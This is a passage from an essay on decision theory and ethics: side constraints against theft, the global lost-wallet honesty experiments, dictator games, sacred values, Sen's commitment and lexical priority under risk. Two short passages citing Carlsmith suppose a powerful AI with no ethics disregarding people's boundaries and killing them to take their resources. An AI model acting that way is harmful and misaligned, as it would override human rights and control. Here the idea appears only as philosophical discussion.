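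so constrained maximisers do better when *p* is more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, they average $1.4 million and the cheats $1.1 million. If *q* rises to 0.4, they average $1.25 million and the cheats $1.4 million.

This argument can hold even when a theft stays secret. Nobody will find out about the thefts in offers 4 and 5, but people might still sense that the woman would steal if she could, and keep her out of their ventures. Her honesty would then be worth money to her even when nobody is watching. But the theft brings in $10 million, so the ventures would have to be worth more than that to her. If she is good at hiding her character, she doesn't have this reason to be honest.

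The more basic objection is that the strong may not need anyone's cooperation. If the woman could take the $3 million whether or not her partner trusted her, she would gain nothing by being trustworthy. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to offer in return. The villagers might well be among them. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, describes Yudkowsky's similar fear that an AI with all the power and no ethics would respect no boundaries, because only power and ethics make them binding. Self-interest can explain why people of roughly equal strength respect each other's rights, but an agent who no longer needs other people would need some other reason to care about their rights.

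### No limit on how much

A side constraint limits how the woman may get money, but not how much she may get. As long as she doesn't steal, she may accept the gift in offer 1 and the wages in offer 2, and keep seeking the next $10 million for the rest of her life.

Nozick welcomed this result. In his best-known example, a society has divided its money in whatever way the reader thinks fair. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up with $250,000, which breaks the pattern, but it is hard to say who has done anything wrong. If everyone was entitled to their money and gave it freely, Nozick argues, Chamberlain is entitled to it now. To preserve the pattern, the state would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money. Robeyns would reply that Chamberlain's fortune can harm people who never bought a ticket,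 for instance if he uses it to buy political influence.

Nozick set one limit on holdings, adapted from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Taking an unowned thing doesn't give a person full ownership of it if losing the use of it leaves others worse off, unless she compensates them. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, for example. This proviso also applies to what owners do later. If someone owns one of several water holes and the others dry up, he may not charge what he likes, even though the drought wasn't his fault. The owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

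The proviso rarely prevents anyone from getting rich. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it on his own terms, even if patients will die without it, because they are no worse off than if he had never made it. Anyone who tries to buy the whole supply of something will drive up its price as she buys. Nozick believed that a free market would never violate the proviso, partly because he compared people's position with how they would live if nobody could own land or resources at all. Almost everyone in a modern economy is better off than that, however much the richest person owns.

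### Niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith imagines an extreme case in which a group of people in a liberal society love paperclips and spend all their spare money on making them. They are kind, honest and hard-working, and everyone else is healthier and richer because of them. They come to own more and more through fair dealing alone, until most of the resources of the future will go into paperclips. They never threaten anybody, and their neighbours keep homes and gardens that are very large by present standards.

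Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it from the case people fear, in which a powerful AI with the same taste kills them and takes what they have. The paperclip lovers have won a competition for resources without attacking anyone. Their neighbours may compete with them for what nobody owns yet, but the waste alone doesn't justify treating them as invaders.

Carlsmith separates two attitudes that can both restrain an agent. Niceness, in his sense, gives other people's preferences some weight in themselves, so someone's not wanting to be killed is itself a reason not to kill him. It also includes helping people, on their own terms, when that requires little sacrifice. Respect for boundaries means accepting that some things are other people's to decide about, such as their bodies, homes and money. Niceness resembles a welfare weight, though it attaches to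 what people want rather than to how well off they are. Respect for boundaries resembles a side constraint, although Carlsmith would allow someone to cross a boundary to prevent child abuse or genocide behind it.

Either attitude can exist without the other. An agent who was only nice might rob the billionaire in offer 5, because he wants to keep his $10 million but a thousand villagers want it too. She might also want to reorganise her neighbours' lives for their own benefit. An agent who only respected boundaries would not rob the billionaire, but she would not help the villagers either, even if they were starving and she could feed them with money she would never miss. Respect for boundaries would be enough for the paperclip lovers to leave their neighbours' gardens alone, but they would need niceness to leave the neighbours a share of everything else.

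## Why do people refuse gains that come at someone else's expense?

Someone might refuse to rob the villagers out of niceness, respect for boundaries, fear, or a wish not to feel like a thief. To tell these motives apart, experimenters change one thing at a time, such as the sum at stake or whose money it is, and see how often people still refuse.

The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), used 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or police station, said he had found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving his name. The wallets were transparent card cases, so employees could see what was inside. Each held a key, a grocery list, three business cards with the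 owner's name and email address, and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. A wallet counted as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The share was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and it did not fall by a statistically significant amount in any country. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing a larger sum.

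| Money in the wallet | Share reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Few people expected this. The researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, and their average guesses were 73 per cent for the empty wallets, 65 per cent for the smaller sum and 55 per cent for the larger. A group of 279 academic economists did a little better, guessing 69, 69 and 66 per cent.

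### Why more money led to more reports

Fear of getting caught probably doesn't explain why employees were more likely to report wallets with more money in them. If it did, the amount should have made a bigger difference where colleagues were watching, where the building had security cameras, or in American states with stricter lost-property laws, but none of these mattered much. Employees weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash either. The researchers collected some of the reported wallets and found more than 98 per cent of the money still there. Employees were also unlikely to be hoping for bigger rewards, because people in a separate survey didn't expect a larger reward for returning a larger sum.

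Cohn and colleagues explain the results with a model that has four parts: the value of the wallet to the finder, the effort of contacting the owner, concern for the owner, and what they call theft aversion, the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief. In a simplified version, the finder does better by reporting the wallet when

α(*K* + *M*) + *tM* > *M* + *c*

Here *M* is the money, *K* is what the key is worth to the owner, *c* is the effort of writing an email, α is the finder's welfare weight for the owner, and *t* is the discomfort of theft for each dollar kept. Another dollar in the wallet adds α + *t* to the left side and 1 to the right, so more money leads to more reports only if α + *t* is greater than 1. For a selfish finder who doesn't mind stealing, α and *t* are both 0. An ordinary altruist cares about the owner, but less than about herself, so concern alone isn't enough to make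 her report more often as the money increases. If her α is 0.3, stealing a dollar must also cause her more than 70 cents' worth of discomfort.

That discomfort must also grow with the sum. If people disliked being a thief equally whatever the amount, that could explain the rise from 46 to 61 per cent, but not the further rise to 72, because someone who keeps $13.45 is already a thief.

To measure concern for the owner separately, the researchers handed in some wallets with $13.45 but no key. A key is valuable only to its owner, so removing it doesn't change what a thief would gain. Employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report a wallet without the key, which is good evidence that some of them cared about the owner.

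The evidence for theft aversion is less direct. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, the team asked more than 2,500 people in the same three countries to imagine receiving one of the wallets and rate, from 0 to 10, how much failing to return it would feel like stealing. The ratings rose with the amount of money, while the key made no reliable difference. This fits the model well, but nobody asked the employees who had handled the real wallets how they felt, and Cohn and colleagues warn that survey answers don't always match behaviour.

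An unreported wallet also isn't necessarily a stolen one. In the three countries, employees failed to report 54 per cent of the wallets without money, which held little worth stealing, presumably because most had forgotten or not bothered. Money may have prompted some of these people to report the wallet while tempting others to steal it, and the reporting rate shows only the net effect. Of every 100 wallets with $94.15, 28 went unreported, and anywhere from none to all of those 28 may have been stolen.

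### Wallets in China

Scientific American reported that reporting rates ranged from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in Switzerland, and many Chinese researchers attributed China's low rate to the method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and went back to collect the wallets. Yan (2023) reports in *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that only 27.4 per cent of the owners got an email, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets. Many employees had apparently kept the wallets safe until someone came to ask for them.

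A blog post by hereticalinsights, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, separates the wallets with money from those without.

| What the researchers counted | Without money | With money |
|---|---|---|
| Someone emailed the owner | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| The team recovered the wallet | 77% | 78.6% |
| The team recovered the wallet and everything in it | 75% | 65.7% |

Money made people more likely to write to the owner, as in the original study, but hardly changed whether they kept the wallet safe. In the last row, money seems to have made them less honest.

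Three of the original researchers object to that row because nobody can steal money from a wallet that has none (Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, 2023, *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*). They simulated 10,000 experiments in which people were equally honest with both kinds of wallet. The wallets with money still came out worse in 96 per cent of the simulations, and significantly worse in 41 per cent. The Chinese team responded in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023). According to the blog, they said that about a quarter of the simulated cases were impossible, such as a missing wallet whose contents were intact. This makes little difference, because the simulation counts every missing wallet as a failure regardless of its contents. Although the comparison is biased, some people did steal, since about one in ten of the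 recovered wallets that had held money no longer contained it.

The two teams also disagree about culture. Yang and colleagues think that people in collectivist societies tend to look after a lost wallet, while people in individualist ones contact the owner. As evidence from within China, they reported that recovery rates were higher in more collectivist provinces. Tannenbaum and colleagues show that this result came from a statistical mistake. The original analysis included a separate term for every city as well as a collectivism score that was the same for everyone in a city, so it couldn't separate the effect of collectivism from other differences between cities. After correcting this, Tannenbaum and colleagues ran 4,400 versions of the analysis and found no significant relationship in any of them, though with only ten cities a real one would have been hard to detect.

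Email can be a poor measure of honesty whether or not collectivism is the reason. In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. Instead of an email address, each wallet had a code that let the finder call the owner through WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. Employees called about 59 per cent of the owners. In the original study, employees in China had emailed only 7 per cent of the owners whose wallets held no money. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because other parts of the design also differed. According to a statement by Tannenbaum that the blog quotes, the original team had also dropped Japan after a pilot because people there took the wallets to nearby police booths.

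The ranking of countries is therefore unreliable. The effect of money within a country is more reliable, since employees had the same means of contacting the owner whether or not the wallet held money. But Hung and colleagues put no money in their wallets, so their field experiment doesn't test that effect. In their online survey of 1,052 Chinese people, money increased theft aversion and a sense of civic duty. It also made people less likely to suspect a scam. Some employees may have reported a wallet with money simply because it looked more genuine.

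### When taking is an option

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) changed the game so that the dictator could also take money. Nearly 200 people played as dictators. In the basic version, both players had $5 and the dictator got another $5 to share or keep. In that version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, 35 per cent gave something, and when they could take all $5, only 10 per cent did.

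A fixed welfare weight can't explain this. If a dictator thinks it best to give $1 when she can't take anything, she should still think so when she can, because the added options are worse by her own standard. Many dictators seem to have given to avoid making the meanest choice available, so once they could take the other player's money, keeping their own already looked decent.

In another version, both players first earned their money by working. Dictators could still take up to $5, but about two-thirds neither gave nor took. On average, dictators took about $1, compared with about $2.50 when the experimenter had handed out the money. The other player lost just as much from a theft in either case, so respect for ownership explains the difference more easily than concern for his welfare does. But dictators may also have felt sorry for someone who had worked for nothing.

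*Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) found the same drop in giving among adults from the general Danish population, even when it was clear who was entitled to the money. *Taking, Giving, and Impure Altruism in Dictator Games* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2014) kept the possible final payoffs the same and varied how much of the money the other player started with. The more a dictator had to take to reach a given division, the more the other player tended to end up with. Many people evidently treat taking a dollar as worse than not giving one, and the welfare weights used for offers 4 and 5 can't capture that difference.

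### The price of someone else's pain

Losing money is a mild harm, so Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making*, used painful electric shocks, adjusted to each person's tolerance. They put 160 people in pairs, with one person in each pair as the decider. Deciders repeatedly chose between fewer shocks with less money and more shocks with more money, for example seven shocks and £10 or ten shocks and £15. They always got the money, but the shocks were sometimes for them and sometimes for the other person, whom they never met. At the end, the researchers carried out one of each decider's choices.

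In one experiment, people gave up about twice as much money to spare another person a shock as to spare themselves one, roughly 40p compared with 20p. If a shock hurts both equally, this implies that they gave the other person's welfare about twice the weight of their own. Yet someone who gave a stranger's welfare that much weight would hand over all the money in a dictator game, and few people do. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people were cautious because they couldn't know how much the shocks hurt someone else, and felt responsible for the result.

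*Harm to Self Outweighs Benefit to Others in Moral Decision Making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) replicated the finding and added choices in which deciders could take shocks to earn the other person money. Most were very reluctant to do so. People who really valued a stranger's welfare above their own would have been willing, so the original result seems to reflect a special reluctance to profit from hurting someone.

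This is close to what a side constraint would predict, except that the deciders would deliver more shocks if the extra pay was high enough. A strict constraint would rule that out however high the pay. The design was poorly suited to detecting such a constraint, however, because many choices were between more shocks and fewer, with no option of delivering none.

### Offers that make refusal firmer

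Some refusals do seem to hold no matter how much is offered. Psychologists call a value sacred if a person won't trade it for any material benefit. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) studied such values in 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each participant read one of three imaginary peace deals. In the settlers' basic deal, Israel gave up nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A third replaced the money with a Palestinian concession, in which the Palestinians gave up the right of refugees to return to their former homes, a right sacred to Palestinians.

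Among settlers who thought it was never permissible to give up the land, the offer of money increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the Palestinian concession reduced both. Palestinians with sacred values reacted similarly to deals that gave up the right of return or control of Jerusalem. Participants who thought these issues were important but not sacred didn't oppose the deals more when money was offered.

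No utility curve that depends only on money and land can explain this, since the second deal gave up the same land as the first and added a large sum of money. The money seems to have made a painful compromise look like a sale. But a sacrifice by the other side softened the refusal.

*Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) found a similar backlash among a minority of Iranians who treated nuclear energy as sacred. Ginges and Atran worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent check. The offers in both studies were also hypothetical, so nobody gave up real money by rejecting them. In *What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), people who could earn real money by letting a stranger receive shocks kept more of it than others said they would when they only imagined the choice.

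### Self-image or respect for a right?

The real sums in these experiments were all small, and an employee who won't steal $94 may still be tempted by $10 million. In the simplified wallet model, theft aversion must keep rising by at least 1 − α for every extra dollar to match temptation, and nobody knows whether it does. The employees also faced some risk of exposure, since the owner might come looking for his wallet, whereas the thefts in offers 4 and 5 are certain to stay secret.

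Even if theft aversion is real, it may not be a separate motive from respect for rights. Someone who believes that the billionaire's money is his will think of herself as a thief if she takes it. Her discomfort would then result from her respect for his right. Another person might care only about avoiding the discomfort. If both were offered a pill that permanently removed guilt, the first would refuse it, while the second would take it and rob the billionaire.

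Excuses can make people more willing to lie for money. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people roll a die where nobody else can see it and get a dollar for each point they report. When only the first roll counts, people lie more if they roll again and see a higher number. The extra rolls don't entitle them to more money, but they make the lie feel less like a lie. Some later online experiments did not find this effect. Where it does occur, it suggests that many people are protecting their self-image more than honouring an obligation. Yet a large minority won't lie even for €150, and Shalvi and colleagues note that most of this research involves people acting alone who can't be caught.

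The wallet experiment can reveal the motives only of people whose behaviour changed with the contents. In the three countries, reporting rates ranged from 46 to 72 per cent depending on the contents, so this group was roughly a quarter of the employees. Nearly half would apparently have reported the wallet whatever was in it. They would include anyone who returns a stranger's property simply because it belongs to the stranger, and anyone who just follows the rules at work.

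## Can a side constraint be written as something to maximise?

Let *u* measure how well an act serves an agent's goals, and let *v* count the violations it involves. An agent with a side constraint maximises *u* subject to *v* = 0. In offer 5, robbing the billionaire adds 2.398 to *u* but has a *v* of 1, so she refuses. Most methods in decision theory start from a single ranking of acts, so decision theorists would prefer a ranking that places refusal above theft.

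The simplest way to build such a ranking is to subtract a penalty *k* for each theft:

*U* = ln *w* − *k* · *v*

With *k* at 3, she refuses offer 5. But she would rob the billionaire of $20 million, which adds ln 21, or 3.04, to her utility. On the logarithmic curve, a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty. With *k* at 10, she would need to gain about $22 billion, more than the billionaire has, so she would never rob him for her own benefit. But if she also gave other people's welfare full weight, she would take $160,000 from him and give $10,000 each to 16 villagers, because their total gain of about 10.3 outweighs the penalty.

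An infinite penalty ensures that no gain can make up for a violation, but it also makes two violations no worse than one. Suppose a seller has signed contracts to sell the same house to two different buyers. She has to break one contract, and if she sells to a third person she breaks both. All her options are infinitely bad, so she has no reason to honour either contract or to care what price she gets.

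A lexical order ranks options by their violations first and uses gains only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The philosopher James Dreier recommends this for absolute constraints, in a passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011).

| Her options | Plain constraint | Penalty of 3 | Infinite penalty | Lexical order |
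|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal $10 million or nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Steal $100 million or nothing | nothing | steals | nothing | nothing |
| Break one contract or two | forbids both | breaks one | indifferent | breaks one |

The lexical order agrees with the constraint whenever the agent has a permitted option. When every option violates the constraint, the constraint provides no basis for choosing among them, while the lexical order ranks the options with the fewest violations highest.

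### An order without a utility function

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that some lexical orders can't be represented by a utility function at all. Whether his result applies here depends on how she measures violations. If she counts them in whole numbers, a function does exist:

*w*/(1 + *w*) − *v*

The first term rises with her wealth but never reaches 1, so no fortune makes up for even one theft. The function is just a bounded utility combined with a finite penalty. It reproduces her ranking of outcomes that are certain, but taking its expected value over gambles would let a large gain outweigh a small chance of theft.

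The difficulty arises if the seriousness of a violation can vary continuously. Suppose she prefers whichever outcome involves stealing less, and considers her final wealth only when the amounts stolen are equal. Let the amount stolen be any real number between 0 and 10, in millions of dollars, and suppose that some function *f* represents her ranking.

1. For each amount, compare two outcomes in which she steals exactly that much, one leaving her with $1 million and the other with $11 million. She prefers the second, so *f* gives it a higher number, and there is a gap between the two numbers.
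2. She prefers either outcome of a smaller theft to either outcome of a larger one. The gap for the smaller theft therefore lies entirely above the gap for the larger, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap, however narrow, contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers). Since the gaps don't overlap, each amount has a fraction that belongs to no other amount.
4. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions. Fractions can be numbered off in an endless list, and real numbers can't. So *f* doesn't exist.

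An actual thief would never run into this problem, because money comes in whole cents, but someone who ranked acts by how much pain they caused might. Her preferences would still be coherent, and she could compare any two outcomes, but there aren't enough real numbers to score every outcome in the order she ranks them.

### Acting against one's own goals

All these rankings treat avoiding theft as one of the things she wants. Amartya Sen has argued since his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* that people sometimes act on reasons of a different kind, which he calls commitment. Someone has a commitment if she thinks the torture of others is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, even though it doesn't make her worse off. If learning about the torture makes her feel sick, Sen calls this sympathy, because the victims' suffering lowers her own welfare.

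Sen called behaviour based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since helping others also relieves the helper's distress. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that the helper may still be aiming to help others and feel better only as a by-product. Peacock distinguishes commitment by the reason for the choice, not by how much welfare the agent expects from it. So the woman may sleep better because she left the villagers alone and still have acted from commitment.

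In later work, Sen separated three assumptions that economists tend to make together. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets them out:

- *Self-centred welfare*: her welfare depends only on her own consumption and the richness of her own life. This is false if the villagers' poverty upsets her.
- *Self-welfare goal*: her only goal is her own welfare. This is false if she wants to help the villagers even at a net cost to herself.
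- *Self-goal choice*: she bases every choice on her own goals. This is false if she won't rob the billionaire even though the money would advance every goal she has, including helping the villagers.

Osmani notes that the economist Gary Becker's models of altruism drop the assumption of self-centred welfare and keep the other two. Adding a welfare weight to an agent's utility function can relax the first two assumptions, but a side constraint conflicts with self-goal choice. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) holds that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even unselfish ones.

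Critics accept that commitment is important but deny that it falls outside rational choice theory. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) summarises two replies. The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposes that economists define a preference as an "all-things-considered" ranking. Commitments then help shape preferences, and a woman who refuses to rob the billionaire prefers, all things considered, not to. Philip Pettit distinguishes "phenomenal" desires, roughly those a person feels as a pull, from "non-phenomenal" desires, which consist only in being disposed to act. He thinks rational choice theory can include commitment if it allows for the second kind.

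Pettit objects most strongly to the idea that a committed agent doesn't act on her own goals. In one of Sen's examples, an airline passenger lowers his window shade so the man beside him can play a computer game. The passenger would rather have the sun, and he thinks the game is a waste of time. Sen says the passenger lets his neighbour pursue a goal that isn't the passenger's own. A critic can answer that the passenger must have had some goal in lowering the shade, if only to be considerate. Hans Bernhard Schmid sides with Sen and suggests that a committed agent may be acting on a goal she shares with others as a group.

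Much of this dispute is about the word "preference". Hausman's definition is coherent, and it lets economists keep their mathematics. But under that definition almost any deliberate act counts as self-goal choice, so calling her refusal self-goal choice doesn't explain it.

### The polite guest

Sen's other challenge concerns the form of a ranking rather than its content. In Osmani's account of Sen's best-known example, a guest leaves the last apple on the table because he doesn't want to appear greedy, but would take one if there were more. In a version that shows the full problem, a guest wants as much cake as he can have without taking the largest slice on the plate.

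| Slices on the plate | The guest takes |
|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | medium |
| Small, medium | small |

No single ranking of the slices can explain both choices, because the first requires medium to rank above small and the second requires small to rank above medium. He also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition under which someone who chooses one option when another is available must not later choose the second when the first is available. Yet he knows what he wants and is following an ordinary rule of manners.

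A constraint against theft doesn't cause this problem, because taking the billionaire's money is theft whatever the other options are. But whether a slice is the largest depends on the other slices, so Sen calls the choice of slice menu-dependent. In his 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, he adds that a choice can also depend on who makes it. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself.

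Sen shows in the same paper that an "as if" preference can mimic such a constraint. For each menu, this preference ranks all the permitted options above all the forbidden ones and keeps the original order within each group. The guest's ranking becomes medium, small, large when there are three slices, and small, medium when there are two. He then always takes the top-ranked slice, as if he were maximising. The method works for any constraint that leaves at least one option open, but it needs a new ranking for each menu. Sen also cautions that formal equivalence doesn't explain the behaviour, since the guest doesn't dislike large slices.

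Describing the options more fully can restore a single ranking. Both of the guest's choices fit a ranking that puts "medium, with a larger slice left" first, "small, with a larger slice left" second and "medium, with none larger" last. Sen calls a result combined with the process that led to it a comprehensive outcome, and the result alone a culmination outcome. If the giver in offer 1 is the same billionaire, offers 1 and 5 leave everybody with the same amount of money, so only a ranking that includes the process can favour the gift over the theft.

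The risk is that fuller descriptions can make any choices count as consistent. If a man prefers tea to coffee on Monday and coffee to tea on Tuesday, someone could call "tea on Monday" and "tea on Tuesday" different options, and by the same method no change in his preferences would ever be inconsistent. A new description is useful only if there is an independent reason to think the difference matters to the person choosing. Good manners are such a reason in the guest's case, as is the billionaire's consent in the case of the gift.

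### Turning moral theories into rankings

Philosophers use the same device on whole moral theories. They consequentialise a theory by restating it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome under a suitable ranking. Portmore (2007) does this by taking whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank. If a theory forbids theft, outcomes in which someone steals rank lower. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible theory can be restated in this way.

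The ranking has to specify whose thefts count, and when. Suppose she uses a lexical order in which *v* counts one of the following.

| Thefts that *v* counts | Her theft would prevent five by other people | Her theft today would prevent five of her own next year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | steals | steals |
| Her own, at any time | refuses | steals |
| Her own, today | refuses | refuses |

Only the last row matches a side constraint. If *v* counted her thefts at any time, she would also hand over her entire $1 million today if that were the only way to keep herself from stealing a dollar next year. The ranking that matches the constraint is therefore relative to both agent and time, so hers differs from a bystander's and will be different tomorrow.

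According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Mark Schroeder objects that nobody outside moral theory has a notion of one outcome being "better relative to" a particular person. Portmore avoids this problem by ranking outcomes by what the agent ought to prefer, which is a familiar idea. Dreier points out that a parent can fittingly prefer her own child's safety to that of someone else's child, whose parent can fittingly prefer the reverse. It is less obvious that she ought to prefer five thefts by strangers to committing one herself. Consequentialisers defend this preference by saying that people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

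### What resists translation

Brown disagrees that every theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a world that ranks higher. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions, and finds familiar theories that break each one.

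Brown's dominance condition resembles the consistency condition that the polite guest violates. Dominance requires that if one act is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong act can't become right in a different choice where the right one is still available. Brown's example of a theory that violates it is a satisficing theory that permits any act producing at least 80 per cent of the greatest well-being available. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the cutoff is 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is wrong. When they produce 100, 80 and 60, the cutoff is 80, so 100 and 80 are both permitted. The act that produces 80 has become right even though the act that produces 100 is still available, so no fixed ranking can reproduce the theory.

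Another condition is that some act is always permitted. A theory that absolutely forbids breaking a contract fails this condition in the case of the house with two buyers. Dreier responds that any theory containing such dilemmas is implausible. Martin Peterson would instead let the ranking run in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Every option is then worse than some other, so every option is wrong. Brown rules out circles by requiring rankings to be transitive, and it is hard to see what maximising would mean when the ranking is circular.

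His remaining condition, agent neutrality, rules out side constraints. Suppose that in one world she steals and her neighbour doesn't, and in another the reverse happens. If each of them had to choose between these worlds, a constraint against stealing would require her to choose the second and her neighbour to choose the first. No ranking shared by both could give that result.

The obvious reply is to rank pairs of a world and a person, so that two people's positions in the same world can rank differently. Brown answers that many such rankings would fit the theory equally well, because the theory tells each person how to compare their own positions but never compares one person's position with another's. Those comparisons between people could go either way without affecting what anyone should do. He concludes that a theory of side constraints gives each person a different thing to maximise,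 rather than a single good for everyone to maximise.

This is a strong objection to saying that all morality consists in promoting *the* good. It is less of a problem for describing a single agent, since she never has to choose between being herself in one world and her neighbour in another. A ranking of her own options is enough to represent her constraint, as long as she always has a permitted act.

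Brown thinks his result is good news for consequentialism, because a view that could absorb every rival would have no content. He thinks it also helps those who accept side constraints. They can say that there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise, which sounds less paradoxical than denying that people should maximise the good.

### Matching verdicts and misstating reasons

Dreier thinks that if the ranking forbids exactly what the constraint forbids, the two are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two theories that cast doubt on this. Under both, people should maximise happiness, but the first theory's reason is that this has the best results, and the second's is that God wills it. Their verdicts match as long as God wills the greatest happiness. But if God turned out to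 want people to torture children for fun, only someone who held the second theory would have to accept that doing so was right.

Rewriting a side constraint as something to maximise can get the direction of explanation wrong. On a consequentialised theory, the reason an agent shouldn't rob a billionaire is that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad, if it is bad at all, only because it is wrong, and the same could be said of theft. Christopher Howard argues that consequentialised theories make it self-indulgent to refuse to kill one person to save five, because they trace the refusal to the agent's preference for clean hands and not to the value of the person she would kill.

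The encyclopedia gives a reply to the charge of self-indulgence on the consequentialisers' behalf. An agent may owe her potential victim respect, and that may be why she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill him. Her preference would then depend on his value and needn't be self-centred. This answers the charge, but the ranking of outcomes then explains little. If respect for the victim is a good enough reason for the preference, it seems a good enough reason to refuse to kill him, whether or not she has that preference.

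Some philosophers want a ranking only for its verdicts. Seth Lazar, for example, consequentialises his own theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when an agent lacks information. A ranking that misstates her reasons may be good enough for that purpose. But she should refuse offer 5 under a lexical order, an infinite penalty or a large enough finite penalty, so her refusal doesn't show which of them to use when an act has only some chance of violating a right.

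## What do rights forbid when harm is uncertain or the stakes are vast?

In offer 5, the woman knows that she would be stealing, but people often have to act without knowing whether they are violating someone's rights. Even the gift in offer 1 might be stolen money. If a side constraint rules out every act that has any chance of violating a right, she has to turn the gift down, however honest the giver seems.

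She would also have to give up nearly everything else. Any drive could kill a pedestrian, and Huemer points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten making. According to Stockholm University, Nozick considered two solutions, banning all risky acts or allowing them and compensating anyone whose rights they violate, but neither is entirely satisfactory.

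An infinite penalty for violations leads to a different absurdity. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) gives the example of a doctor who can cure a dying patient with any of three drugs, which have a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one in 100 million chance of killing him. All three drugs carry an infinite expected penalty, so the doctor may as well use the riskiest. A lexical order would at least rank the safest drug above the other two. But if the patient is unconscious and can't consent, and letting him die violates no right, it would rank giving him nothing above all three.

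At the opposite extreme, the constraint could apply only when a violation is certain. Since hardly anything is certain, it would almost never apply.

### The trouble with a cut-off

Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that the obvious compromise leads to contradictory verdicts. The compromise is to forbid an act absolutely if its chance of violating a right is above some figure, such as 5 per cent, and to let the consequences decide below that. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer can save them only by shooting him, and she doesn't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to kill him if he isn't doing it on purpose.

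If there is a 4 per cent chance that the skier is innocent, the rescuer may shoot. Now add a second skier, who threatens ten other people on another slope and also has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the first. She may shoot him too. But if she shoots both, her chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

which is above the cut-off. She may shoot each of them, whatever she does about the other, and yet she may not shoot both.

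It can make sense for two permissible acts to be wrong in combination. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but which explodes if she cuts both, because cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other. Shooting one skier doesn't change the effect of shooting the other, so it is hard to see why two justified shots should be absolutely forbidden together.

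One way to restore consistency is to apply the cut-off to the total risk from everything an agent does, so that the first shot uses up most of her allowance. Huemer objects that courts would then have to stop convicting people. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is one in 20,000, a far stricter standard than any real court uses. After 1,026 convictions, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person exceeds the 5 per cent cut-off. If each juror has her own allowance instead, a juror who has already convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence must be about 99 per cent certain of guilt to convict again, while a juror who has never convicted anyone needs only 95 per cent certainty.

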